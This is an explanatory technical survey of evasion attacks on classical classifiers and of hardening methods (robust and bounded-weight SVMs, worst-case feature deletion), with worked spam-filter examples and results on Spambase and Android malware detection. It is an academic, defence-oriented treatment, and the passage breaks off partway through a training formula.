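# Training classifiers that resist evasion: robust support vector machines, tree ensembles, retraining and randomised decisions

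## What evasion is and how resistance to it is defined

An evasion attack is a change to an input at test time, made so that a fixed, trained classifier mislabels it. For example, a spammer breaks up words that a mail filter penalises, or pads the message with words from ordinary correspondence. A fraudster sends many small payments instead of one huge payment that would attract attention. Researchers have worked on the problem since the early 2000s. They call their remedies hardening, which covers any change to training or to the decision rule that aims to make evasion harder.

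A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to a class, here malicious (+1) or benign (−1). It works on a feature vector, a list of numbers that software computes from the email, program or transaction. In a simple spam filter, the vector has one entry per word, which is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score, which is higher for inputs that look more malicious, and flags the input as malicious if the score reaches a threshold. Most authors set the threshold to zero and adjust the score by a constant, called the offset, instead.

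Training sets the parameters of the score so that the total loss on labelled examples is small. A common loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), where the margin is the label times the score. It is zero only when the input is on the correct side of the threshold with a margin of at least 1.

In an evasion attack, the attacker adapts to a classifier already in use and leaves its training examples unchanged. *When Not to Classify* (2017) distinguishes evasion from data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts those examples, and from reverse engineering, in which the attacker sends queries to learn a hidden decision rule. Poisoning also happens earlier, before the classifier exists.

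### The cheapest change that works

Suppose a spam filter gives "cash" a weight of +2, "winner" +1 and "meeting" −1.5, with an offset of −1.2. A message with "cash" and "winner" scores 2 + 1 − 1.2 = 1.8, and the filter flags it. If the spammer removes only "cash", the score falls to −0.2 and the message gets through.

A second filter gives "cash" and "winner" a weight of 1.5 each. The unaltered message scores 1.8 under both filters. With the second, dropping either word or adding "meeting" lowers the score to 0.3, which is still spam, so the spammer needs two changes.

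Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, state the spammer's task in general form. He has an ideal instance $x^A$, the message he would send if no filter stood in the way, and a cost function $c$ for how much he loses by sending $x'$ instead. He looks for

$$\min_{x'} \; c(x', x^A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < 0,$$

where $f$ is the score. This is the optimal evasion problem. If the cheapest solution exceeds his budget, he sends the ideal instance and takes his chances. Whichever message serves him best under these rules is his best response. Li and Vorobeychik read the ideal instances off the training data, one for each malicious example, which is convenient but a little generous: spam in a real archive may already be the disguised version of something else.

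Much depends on the cost function, which is usually a distance. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) uses four distances. The last column of the table gives the value of each when one feature changes by 3, another changes by 4 and the rest do not change.

| Distance | Definition | A concrete meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features that change | words a spammer adds or deletes | 2 |
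| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | total money a fraudster shifts between payments | 7 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | overall difference in brightness between two images | 5 |
| L-infinity | largest change to any one feature | the most that any single pixel brightens or darkens | 4 |

An attacker who minimises the L0 norm changes few features, by any amount, whereas minimising L-infinity allows small changes to every feature. With yes/no features, L1 equals L0 and L2 ranks changes in the same order. L-infinity is 1 for every change, however many features it alters, so it is useless for a filter of this kind.

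Some words matter more to the sender than others. Suppose that removing "cash" costs the spammer 3 because it carries his sales pitch, while any other change costs 1. Against the first filter, he now keeps "cash", drops "winner" and adds "meeting", which brings the score to −0.7 at a cost of 2. The same two changes beat the second filter, so its evened-out weights make evasion no more costly for this spammer. A claim that a classifier resists evasion therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, at what cost, and what he knows about the classifier.

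Alternatively, one can fix the attacker's budget and measure how innocent an input can be made to look within it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) prefer this version in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They reason that an input that only just crosses the threshold will be caught if the defender moves the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker lowers the score as far as the budget allows.

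### Adversarial risk

Resistance to a single message is easy to state. For a whole classifier one needs an average, or a sum, over everything it will face. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, write the adversarial risk on the training data as

$$\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} \ell\big(f_w(x_i), -1\big) \;+\; \sum_{i:\,y_i=+1} \ell\big(f_w(\mathcal{O}(w, x_i)), +1\big) \;+\; \alpha \lVert w \rVert_p^p .$$

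In this slightly adapted notation, $w$ is the classifier's weights, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\mathcal{O}(w, x_i)$ is the attacker's best response to those weights when his ideal instance is $x_i$. The last term is the usual penalty on large weights. Only malicious inputs change, since honest senders do not disguise their mail.

The toy filters show how this sum trades off catching disguised spam against passing honest messages. Suppose the spammer can make one change, to any word. Against the first filter he drops "cash", and the hinge loss on his message is 1.2. Against the second, no single change helps him, so he sends the original and the loss is 0. But an honest message that contains only "winner", such as a school's prize announcement, has the same feature vector as the disguised spam, so no rule that depends on the vector alone can block one and pass the other. The first filter passes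 the school's message with a loss of 0.8, while the second flags it with a loss of 1.3. Ignoring the penalty, the second filter has the lower adversarial risk if there are at most two such honest messages for every spam of this type, and the first does if there are three or more.

Minimising the sum is a two-level problem, because the attacker's response depends on the weights that the learner is still choosing. For every trial value of $w$, the learner must solve an inner optimisation problem for each malicious example, and the solution can change abruptly as $w$ changes. Suppose the learner gradually moves weight from "cash" to "winner", keeping the total at 3. As long as "winner" weighs less than 1.2, dropping "cash" works and the loss on the spam stays above 1. At 1.2 the trick stops working, the spammer reverts to his original message, and the loss falls at once to 0. Methods that follow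 the slope of the loss cannot detect such a drop in advance.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side (here the defender) commits first and the other sees that choice before replying. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) addresses a further difficulty, which is that the attacker may have several equally good replies. With weights of 1.5 and 1.5, the spammer can drop both spam words, or drop either one and add "meeting". All three options take two changes and score −1.2, so the tie is harmless here. When some replies hurt the learner more than others, Benfield and colleagues assume that the attacker picks the one that hurts it most.

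A different definition is common in theoretical work. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) lets an adversary replace any input, including benign ones, with the most damaging point in a neighbourhood around it, and averages the resulting loss. If the neighbourhood contains only the input itself, this is ordinary risk. The two definitions can give different results for the same filter. With one change allowed, the most damaging edit against the second filter lowers the spam's score to 0.3, which gives a hinge loss of 0.7. But the filter still flags the message, so a spammer for whom changes take effort would not make the edit. The worst-case definition guards against more attacks, but it may sacrifice accuracy to stop some that nobody has a reason to make.

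Both definitions are of little use unless the altered input still belongs to its original class. If a spam message is changed so much that it no longer sells anything, getting it past the filter is not a meaningful evasion. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) therefore defines a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the altered input the same label as before. The cost-based definition has to rely on the attacker's budget to exclude changes that alter the input's class.

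Papers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the strongest attack the threat model allows. That attack is often hard to find, and a weak search makes any classifier look robust, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns. A low training loss is not reliable evidence of robustness either. Minimising the number of errors directly is intractable, so training usually minimises a substitute such as the hinge loss, in the expectation that errors will fall with it. This is not guaranteed when an attacker can alter every input. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) states that no convex loss, which includes the hinge loss, is adversarially consistent, meaning that minimising the adversarial loss need not minimise the adversarial error. The finished classifier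 therefore still has to be tested against attacks, even if its training objective has been minimised perfectly.

### A spammer who knows everything, and one who has to ask

The formal study of evasion goes back to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). The paper starts from naive Bayes, the standard spam filter at the time, which adds up the evidence for spam word by word. It gives the filter and the spammer separate gains and costs, and assumes the spammer knows the filter completely. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of word changes that closes the gap between his message's score and the threshold, which the paper calls the minimum cost camouflage. He makes the changes only if they cost less than he gains by getting through.

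The defender then works backwards from each incoming message $x'$, adding up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that this spammer would have turned into $x'$. In the three-word example, a message containing only "winner" becomes suspicious because the spammer would turn a message containing "cash" and "winner" into it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when nobody tampered with them, and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 and the ordinary filter missed 408.

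The set-up behind these numbers favours the defender. The simulated spammer responds to the old filter, and the new filter then responds to him with full knowledge of his costs. The defender therefore moves last, whereas minimising adversarial risk assumes that the attacker does. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for more rounds, the filter's performance kept swinging between two values. Words that had made spam look innocent in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again.

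Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the assumption that a spammer knows everything about the filter. Real attackers have to learn about it, for instance by sending messages to a test account and seeing which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek therefore asked how many such queries an attacker needs to find an evasion with a low cost, though not necessarily the lowest. Their cost function is a weighted L1 distance from the attacker's ideal instance $x^A$, $\sum_i a_i |x_i - x_i^A|$, where $a_i$ is the weight on feature $i$.

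For linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum like the one above, the answer is bad for defenders. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as he likes with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. He only needs to find the feature with the most weight per unit of cost and change it. If the features are yes/no and every change has the same cost, he can guarantee a total cost of at most twice the minimum. He starts with a message that gets through and works back towards his ideal one, undoing a change or replacing two changes with one whenever the message would still get through.

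Lowd and Meek tried the second procedure on two linear filters, naive Bayes and a maximum-entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half of the successful runs, the attacker's changes were within 17% of the minimum needed, and they never exceeded it by more than 50%. With a list of the 1,000 most common English words, the median attack took about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against the maximum-entropy model. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against the maximum-entropy model, the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's decision. Because sending thousands of test messages takes resources, Li and Vorobeychik limit their spammer's queries as well as changes.

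Keeping a classifier secret looks like a weak defence. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from a given family, an attacker who observes enough of its decisions can efficiently learn it too. This is a fair reason to design against an opponent who knows the classifier, but it doesn't imply that the defender knows the opponent. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, say it is unrealistic in security work to assume that each side knows the other's costs and gains, and they treat the attacker's reply as a random quantity that the defender must forecast. Most hardening methods take the simpler course of assuming a cost function for the attacker.

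### Where a defence can act

The defender can change the training so that no single easy edit is enough to change the decision, as when the weights went from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 1.5. The defender can also keep the trained classifiers and change the decision rule. Vorobeychik and Li study a defender who keeps two classifiers and picks one at random for each input. If the defender picks between the two toy filters with equal probability, a spammer who drops "cash" gets through only half the time, but one who drops both words always gets through.

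## Support vector machines trained for the worst small change

The linear support vector machine (SVM) is one of the simplest classifiers to harden during training, because one can calculate the most damaging small change to an input exactly. It scores an input as $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is the offset. Ordinary training solves

$$\min_{w,b}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \;+\; C\sum_{i} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\big).$$

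The sum is the hinge loss on the training examples. The first term is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The constant $C$ sets the balance between the two.

*Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) also explains the penalty geometrically. The distance from an input to the boundary, where the score is zero, is $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert_2$. The strip between the scores −1 and +1 is therefore $2/\lVert w\rVert_2$ wide, and smaller weights make it wider. With $w = (3, 4)$, the L2 norm is 5, and an input with a margin of 1.2 lies 0.24 from the boundary.

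### The worst case for one input

Suppose the attacker can add any vector $\delta$ to the input, as long as its norm is at most $e$. The margin then changes by $y\,(w \cdot \delta)$. The hinge loss never falls when the margin shrinks, so the attacker's best move is whichever one shrinks the margin most. The largest reduction he can achieve is $e$ times

$$\lVert w\rVert_* = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le 1} w\cdot\delta,$$

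which mathematicians call the dual norm of $w$. The worst-case hinge loss follows at once:

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y(w\cdot x+b) + e\,\lVert w\rVert_*\big).$$

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, state that the Lp norm is dual to the Lq norm when 1/p + 1/q = 1. L2 is therefore its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other.

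Take a malicious input with a margin of 1.2, weights $w = (3,4)$ and $e = 0.1$. Its loss before the attack is 0.

| Norm that limits the attacker | His best move | Dual norm of w | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.06, −0.08) | L2: 5 | 1 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |
| L-infinity | (−0.1, −0.1) | L1: 7 | 1 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0.5 |
| L1 | (0, −0.1) | L-infinity: 4 | 1 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 |

The L1 attacker changes only the feature with the largest weight, while the L-infinity attacker changes both. None of the three attackers evades the classifier, since the margin stays above zero in every case. An attacker reaches the boundary when $e$ equals the margin divided by the dual norm, which is 0.24 for L2, about 0.17 for L-infinity and 0.3 for L1. If features can take any value, this division gives the exact robust accuracy of a linear classifier, so a better search could not find a stronger attack.

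Training on the worst-case loss is also easy. For any fixed $\delta$, the hinge loss is a convex function of the weights, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so standard solvers find the best weights. The attacker here always makes the most damaging change, whether or not it evades the classifier, so the loss has no sudden jumps, unlike the toy spam filter's. If only malicious inputs can change, the term $e\lVert w\rVert_*$ is added only to their losses.

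A stricter version in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) minimises the L2 norm of the weights while requiring every training input to keep a margin of at least 1 after the worst L-infinity change of size $c$. The inputs that only just meet this requirement are the adversarial support vectors. The problem has a solution only if a linear rule can separate the two classes even after the attack, which is a demanding condition for spam data.

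### What ordinary regularisation protects against

The worst-case loss contains a norm of $w$, and ordinary SVM training already penalises a norm of $w$. It is tempting to conclude that every regularised SVM is a robust one. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this is true in a particular sense. If no linear rule separates the training classes perfectly, then the problem

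$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert_* \le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big)$$

is equivalent to the regularised problem

$$\min_{w,b}\; c\,\lVert w\rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big).$$

The standard SVM squares the norm, but it gives the same solutions for a suitable choice of $c$.

The adversary in this theorem has one budget $c$ for all $m$ training points together. He does best to use it all on one point that is already misclassified. With $w = (3,4)$ and an L2 budget of 0.1, moving a point with a margin of −0.5 raises its loss from 1.5 to 2.0, an increase of $c\lVert w\rVert_2 = 0.5$. Moving the point with a margin of 1.2 would raise the loss by only 0.3, because its loss stays at zero until its margin falls below 1. Splitting the budget between points cannot raise the total loss by more than 0.5.

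This is why the theorem needs classes that overlap. If no linear rule separates them, every choice of $w$ misclassifies some point, and the adversary can use his whole budget to increase the loss there. If a linear rule does separate them, all the points may lie beyond the margin, and the penalty is then larger than the damage he can do. A linear rule can usually separate the classes when there are as many features as training examples, which is common for text.

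A shared budget is a poor description of evasion. Each spammer disguises his own message, and one spammer's changes don't use up another's allowance. If every one of the $m$ inputs can move by $e$, the total loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+e\lVert w\rVert_*\big)\;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)+m\,e\,\lVert w\rVert_*.$$

Regularisation can therefore cover separate budgets too, but the coefficient has to be $m$ times as large. With 1,000 training points, a shared budget of 0.1 averages 0.0001 per point. Even with the larger coefficient the two problems differ, because the regularised one adds the full $e\lVert w\rVert_*$ even for points far enough on the right side that their loss would still be zero after the attack.

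Xu and colleagues considered noise as well as spammers. They regard separate budgets as too pessimistic for noise, because random disturbances rarely push every point in its worst direction at once. They cite earlier experiments in which an ordinary regularised classifier often did better than one trained with separate budgets when the disturbance was neutral rather than adversarial. Under their view of regularisation, one can also choose its strength by setting $c$ to the expected total disturbance instead of tuning it by trial.

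The theorem does not show that an ordinary SVM withstands evasion at test time. It concerns the summed loss on the training set when all the training points share one perturbation budget. One has to measure separately how well the SVM detects new malicious inputs when each can move by $e$. Summaries of the result sometimes blur the difference between a shared budget and a limit on each point. The abstract of Ginodi's thesis describes an adversary who can move points within a ball of fixed radius, although the formula later in the thesis uses a shared budget.

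The equivalence also depends on the kind of problem. *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Torkamani, 2016) extends it to SVMs that predict structured outputs, such as labels for all the nodes of a network. For linear regression, Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that training for the worst case is equivalent to regularising only under certain conditions, which they identify.

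More recent work deals with separate budgets directly. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) takes support vector regression, which predicts a number by fitting a band around the data, and surrounds each data point with a region that the adversary can move it within, aiming to fit the whole region inside the band. The paper derives upper and lower bounds on the adversarial risk from the training set alone. These bounds are closer to what a defender wants to know than the equivalence theorem is, though they are for regression, and spam filtering is a classification problem.

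### Attackers who are limited feature by feature

A single norm treats all features alike. In practice, some features have a natural range, and moving one across its whole range may make the fraud fail. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) limits the attacker to a separate interval for each feature and trains SVMs against two models of the attacker. In both, the attacker can change only malicious inputs.

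The free-range attacker knows only the smallest and largest value of each feature. He can move a feature's value up to a fraction $C_f$ of the distance to either end of its range. If a spam message has 12 exclamation marks and the range is 0 to 20, then with $C_f = 0.5$ he can remove up to 6 or add up to 4. With $C_f = 1$ he can give every feature any value in its range.

Minimising the worst case over intervals was not new. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2003 report by El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis on data known only to within intervals. (Xu and colleagues use the term "box-type" for any model with a separate budget per input, even if the region around the input is a ball.)

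The restrained attacker moves towards a target $x^t$, for instance the average legitimate message, and finds it harder to move features that are further away. For each feature, the fraction of the way that he can go is

$$C_\xi\left(1 - C_\delta\,\frac{|x^t - x|}{|x|+|x^t|}\right).$$

Both constants lie between 0 and 1. A larger $C_\xi$ or a smaller $C_\delta$ makes the attacker more aggressive. If the average legitimate message has 3 exclamation marks and both constants are 1, the spammer whose message has 12 can move 40% of the way to that average, to 8.4. If $C_\delta$ is 0.5 instead, he can move 70% of the way, to 5.7.

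Under this formula with $C_\delta = 1$, a feature that is zero in the original cannot change. This spammer therefore could not use one of the oldest tricks against spam filters, which is to pad a message with innocent words that it did not already contain.

For fixed weights, the attacker's problem is linear in his changes, so he pushes each feature to whichever end of its interval lowers the score. Zhou and colleagues replace this inner problem with its linear-programming dual, which turns the two-level problem into a single convex one. This adds two auxiliary variables for every feature of every training example, and the experiments used small training samples. For spam, Zhou and colleagues trained on 10% of half of Spambase, a collection of 4,601 messages with 57 features. For web pages, they trained on 2% of half of a set of 350,000 pages with 254 features.

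At test time they moved each malicious input some fraction of the way towards a randomly chosen benign one. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Data and classifier | No attack | 30% of the way | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, ordinary SVM | 88.1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| Spambase, free-range ($C_f = 0.5$) | 87.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| Spambase, restrained ($C_\delta = 0.5$, $C_\xi = 1$) | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 80.4 |
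| Web spam, ordinary SVM | 87.4 | 76.9 | 64.4 | 53.4 |
| Web spam, free-range ($C_f = 0.5$) | 68.4 | 64.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 |
| Web spam, restrained ($C_\xi = 0.5$, $C_\delta = 1$) | 85.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 64.1 |

The restrained runs had their own ordinary SVM for comparison, whose results differ from those in the table by about two points at most.

On Spambase, hardening lowers accuracy by about a point without an attack and raises it by more than twelve points under the 70% attack. On web spam, where the classes lie closer together, training against the free-range attacker lowers accuracy by 19 points without an attack. With $C_f$ at 0.7 or more, accuracy on web spam is 60.6% at every attack strength, the same as if the classifier gave every page the same label. That is the best a classifier can do against an attacker who can make his page look like any other, but real attackers rarely have that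 much freedom.

In Zhou and colleagues' results for web spam without an attack, the restrained SVM avoids a loss only at the mildest settings, although they write that it suffers none. At $C_\xi = 0.5$, the low end of their recommended range, it loses 1.6 points against the baseline from the same run, and at 0.9 it loses about 5. They advise starting from the attack strength that domain experts expect and raising it until performance begins to drop.

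The simulated attack is also weaker than the one assumed in training. It moves inputs towards a random benign input without using the classifier's weights. Zhou and colleagues chose a mismatched attack on purpose, so that the test would not favour their own model. This is a sensible way to check whether the method depends on guessing the attack correctly. But the results do not measure robust accuracy, because an attacker who knew the weights would do more damage with the same freedom to change inputs.

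### What changes with kernels

Many SVMs are not linear in the original features. A kernel SVM scores an input by its similarity to the training examples,

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) + b,$$

where $k$ is the kernel, a similarity function. Mathematically, this is still a linear classifier, but in another space, often with vastly more dimensions, into which a map $\Phi$ carries every input. Xu and colleagues call it the feature space; "kernel space" avoids confusion with the list of features that the attacker can change.

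Their theorem carries over to kernel space, but so does the adversary. He now moves $\Phi(x)$, whereas a real attacker can only move $x$. Xu and colleagues connect the two by bounding how far $\Phi(x)$ moves when $x$ does. For the popular Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2)$, the distance is

$$\lVert\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\rVert = \sqrt{2-2\exp(-\gamma\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2)}.$$

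With $\gamma = 1$, an L2 change of 0.1 to the input moves it by about 0.14 in kernel space, so a classifier that withstands every move of that size in kernel space also withstands every L2 change of 0.1 to the input.

Most points within 0.14 of $\Phi(x)$ do not correspond to any input, so the classifier loses accuracy by being trained to resist impossible attacks. The Gaussian kernel also makes the training classes separable, and for separable classes the penalty is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

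Working with changes to the input itself is harder, because the worst move no longer has a simple formula. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes adversarial training of kernel classifiers as an open problem. One difficulty is that ordinary kernel training is guaranteed a solution that is a finite sum over the training examples, as in the formula for $f$ above, but this guarantee no longer holds when each example can move. The paper's method minimises a convex upper bound on the robust loss. Without an attacker, it reduces to kernel logistic regression, a close relative of the SVM with a smoother loss. The method avoids replacing input changes with changes in kernel space, which the paper considers often over-conservative. But because it minimises only an upper bound, the defender still doesn't know how close the resulting classifier is to the best possible one.

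### Few weights or many

With a linear classifier, the defender's choice of penalty should depend on the attacker. The weight vectors $w = (3, 4)$ and $w = (0, 5)$ have the same L2 norm, but an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.7 with the first and 0.5 with the second. An L1 attacker with the same budget lowers it by 0.4 and 0.5. Concentrating the weight on one feature therefore reduces the damage from an L-infinity attacker but increases the damage from an L1 attacker.

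This explains why L1 regularisation, the usual way to obtain a classifier with few non-zero weights, can help or harm. It protects against someone who alters every feature slightly, such as the brightness of every pixel, because changing a feature with zero weight doesn't affect the score. But it helps a spammer who changes a few words completely, because it concentrates the score on the words he will change. The right penalty against the spammer is the L-infinity norm of $w$, the size of the largest weight. Minimising it tends to produce many weights of equal size.

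Both toy spam filters have an L1 norm of 4.5, but the largest weight is 2 in the first and 1.5 in the second. If their features were continuous, an L-infinity attacker would do equally well against either filter, but a spammer who edits individual words finds the second harder to evade.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested this on spam, malicious PDF files and handwritten digits. They combined the hinge loss with several penalties. Besides L1, L2 and L-infinity, they tried the elastic net, which mixes L1 with squared L2, and their own octagonal penalty,

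$$(1-\rho)\lVert w\rVert_1 + \rho\lVert w\rVert_\infty ,$$

in which a larger $\rho$ gives up sparsity for resistance to attackers who change few features. They wanted the compromise because sparse classifiers are cheaper to run, particularly on phones and embedded devices.

The spam classifiers used 200 words as yes/no features, and the attacker could add or remove any of them. The PDF classifiers counted 114 keywords, and the attacker could only increase the counts, since deleting a keyword may break the file. In both tasks the attacker knew the weights, and the L-infinity SVM lost performance most slowly as more features were changed. The octagonal SVM held up reasonably well with far fewer non-zero weights. On the digits, where the attacker wanted a 9 to pass for an 8, the L-infinity and octagonal SVMs did better against L1 attacks, and the standard and elastic-net SVMs did better against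 L2 attacks. This result comes from a single example image, but it agrees with the theory.

To compare classifiers, Demontis and colleagues measure how even the weights are by

$$E = \frac{\lVert w\rVert_1}{d\,\lVert w\rVert_\infty},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. $E$ is 1 if all weights have the same size and $1/d$ if only one is non-zero. The toy filters score 0.75 and 1. The measure misled on the PDF data, where the octagonal SVM had less even weights than the standard SVM and was still harder to evade. An attacker who can only add keywords has no use for the ones that count against him, so the evenness of those weights is irrelevant.

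### Bounded weights in an Android malware detector

The fullest test of even weights concerns Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones. Drebin inspects an app without running it and records yes/no features, such as whether the app requests permission to send text messages or contains a call that reads the phone's identity number. A linear SVM then scores them. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, replaced it with a secure SVM (Sec-SVM), which solves the same problem as the ordinary one with an upper and a lower bound on each weight:

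$$w_k^{\text{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\text{ub}}, \quad k = 1,\dots,d.$$

Bounding the weights limits evasion because an attacker who changes $K$ yes/no features can lower the score by at most the sum of the $K$ largest weights in absolute value, and so by at most $K$ times the largest. Unlike the theorem on shared budgets, this holds for every app at test time. Separate bounds for different features also let the defender rely less on those that are easy to fake.

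However, the bounds alone are not enough, because dividing all the weights and the offset by ten makes the largest weight ten times smaller without changing any decision. The bounds help only because the hinge loss still penalises margins below 1, and reaching that margin with smaller weights requires using more features.

Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time. After each step, the algorithm moves any weight that has left its permitted interval back to the nearest end. Demontis and colleagues choose the bounds by cross-validation, from 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in each direction. They score each choice by its detection rate without an attack plus 0.01 times its average detection rate under simulated attacks, so the attacks influence the choice of bounds but not the training.

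The data contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues trained on 30,000 apps and kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. They compared Sec-SVM with Drebin's original SVM and with an earlier method of evening out the weights, which averages 50 SVMs, each trained on a random subset of the examples and features.

The strongest attacker knows all the weights and works through the features from the largest absolute weight down, adding those that lower the score and removing those that raise it. He cannot remove anything from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, because the app would stop working. For a linear classifier with independent yes/no features, no attack with the same number of changes lowers the score more.

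Demontis and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of benign apps. Without an attack, the averaged SVMs detected more than 96% of the malware, and the other two slightly less. Under attack, the original SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, and Sec-SVM's after fifteen. The paper calls this about a tenfold improvement, but the ratio of these figures is 7.5. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the original SVM, about 1 in the averaged SVMs and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

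With Sec-SVM, the attacker also usually gained more by removing features than by adding them, because the selected bounds allowed larger weights for features typical of malware than for those typical of benign apps. An attacker can generally add a permission or a piece of code that never runs without harming the app, but to remove a suspicious call he has to hide it, for instance by encryption, which can introduce new suspicious calls or crash the app. Counting all changes as equally hard therefore probably understates the benefit of Sec-SVM.

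Demontis and colleagues tried going further by keeping only manifest features, which the attacker cannot remove. The resulting classifier detected significantly less malware, even when nobody attacked.

Some attacks can succeed whatever weights the classifier uses. In one simulation, the attacker did not know the classifier and made his malware resemble benign apps, feature by feature. This took more changes than the informed attack, but after enough of them the feature vectors of malicious and benign apps were nearly the same. Demontis and colleagues attribute this weakness to Drebin's features, not to how it learns. The same applies to an app that encrypts its malicious code and unpacks it only when it runs, because Drebin never analyses that code.

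## Learning to withstand deleted features and known transformations

Capping every weight, as Sec-SVM does, guards against attackers who change few features, but the caps don't depend on what a particular input contains. A defender often knows more about which changes to expect. For example, spam with one word missing is still spam, and a handwritten 4 shifted one pixel to the left is still a 4. Researchers call a set of changes that should not change the label an invariance. The defender can build an invariance into the training loss by finding, for each example, the change in the set that would hurt the classifier most.

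### The worst K deletions

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, train a linear SVM for an opponent who deletes $K$ features from each input by setting them to zero. The deletions could represent a spammer who stops using certain words or a camera with dead pixels. The opponent chooses different features for each input. He also tampers with legitimate messages as well as spam, and in that respect the model fits failing sensors better than spammers.

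The margin of a linear classifier is a sum of contributions $c_j = y\,w_j x_j$, one per feature. (The offset counts as an extra feature that nobody can delete.) The opponent does the most damage by deleting the $K$ largest contributions. If $s_K$ is their sum, the worst-case hinge loss is

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_j c_j + s_K\Big).$$

Suppose four features contribute 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1, which gives a margin of 2.1 and a loss of 0. With $K=1$ the opponent deletes the first feature, the margin falls to 0.9 and the loss rises to 0.1. With $K=2$ he also deletes the second, which leaves a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.7. He does not delete the last feature, because that would raise the margin.

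The learner has to minimise a loss that itself contains a maximum. Listing all the possible deletions is hopeless, since there are about 43 billion ways to choose 10 features out of 57. Globerson and Roweis avoid the list by letting the opponent delete fractions $a_j$ of features, between 0 and 1, that add up to $K$. This freedom doesn't help him. The total $\sum_j a_j c_j$ is linear in the fractions, so he still does best by deleting the $K$ largest contributions completely. But his problem is now a linear program, and it has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value:

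$$s_K = \min_{z,\;v\ge 0}\; Kz+\sum_j v_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad z+v_j\ge c_j \;\text{ for all } j.$$

One can read $z$ as a fixed amount counted for each deletion and $v_j$ as an extra amount for each feature that contributes more than $z$. In the example with $K=2$, setting $z=0.6$ requires an extra 0.6 for the first feature only. The total is 2 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, which equals 1.2 + 0.6. Setting $z$ to 0 or 1 gives 2.2, which is too high.

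Because the dual is a minimisation, it merges with the learner's own:

$$\min_{w,t,z,v}\; \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert_2^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+t_i\big)$$

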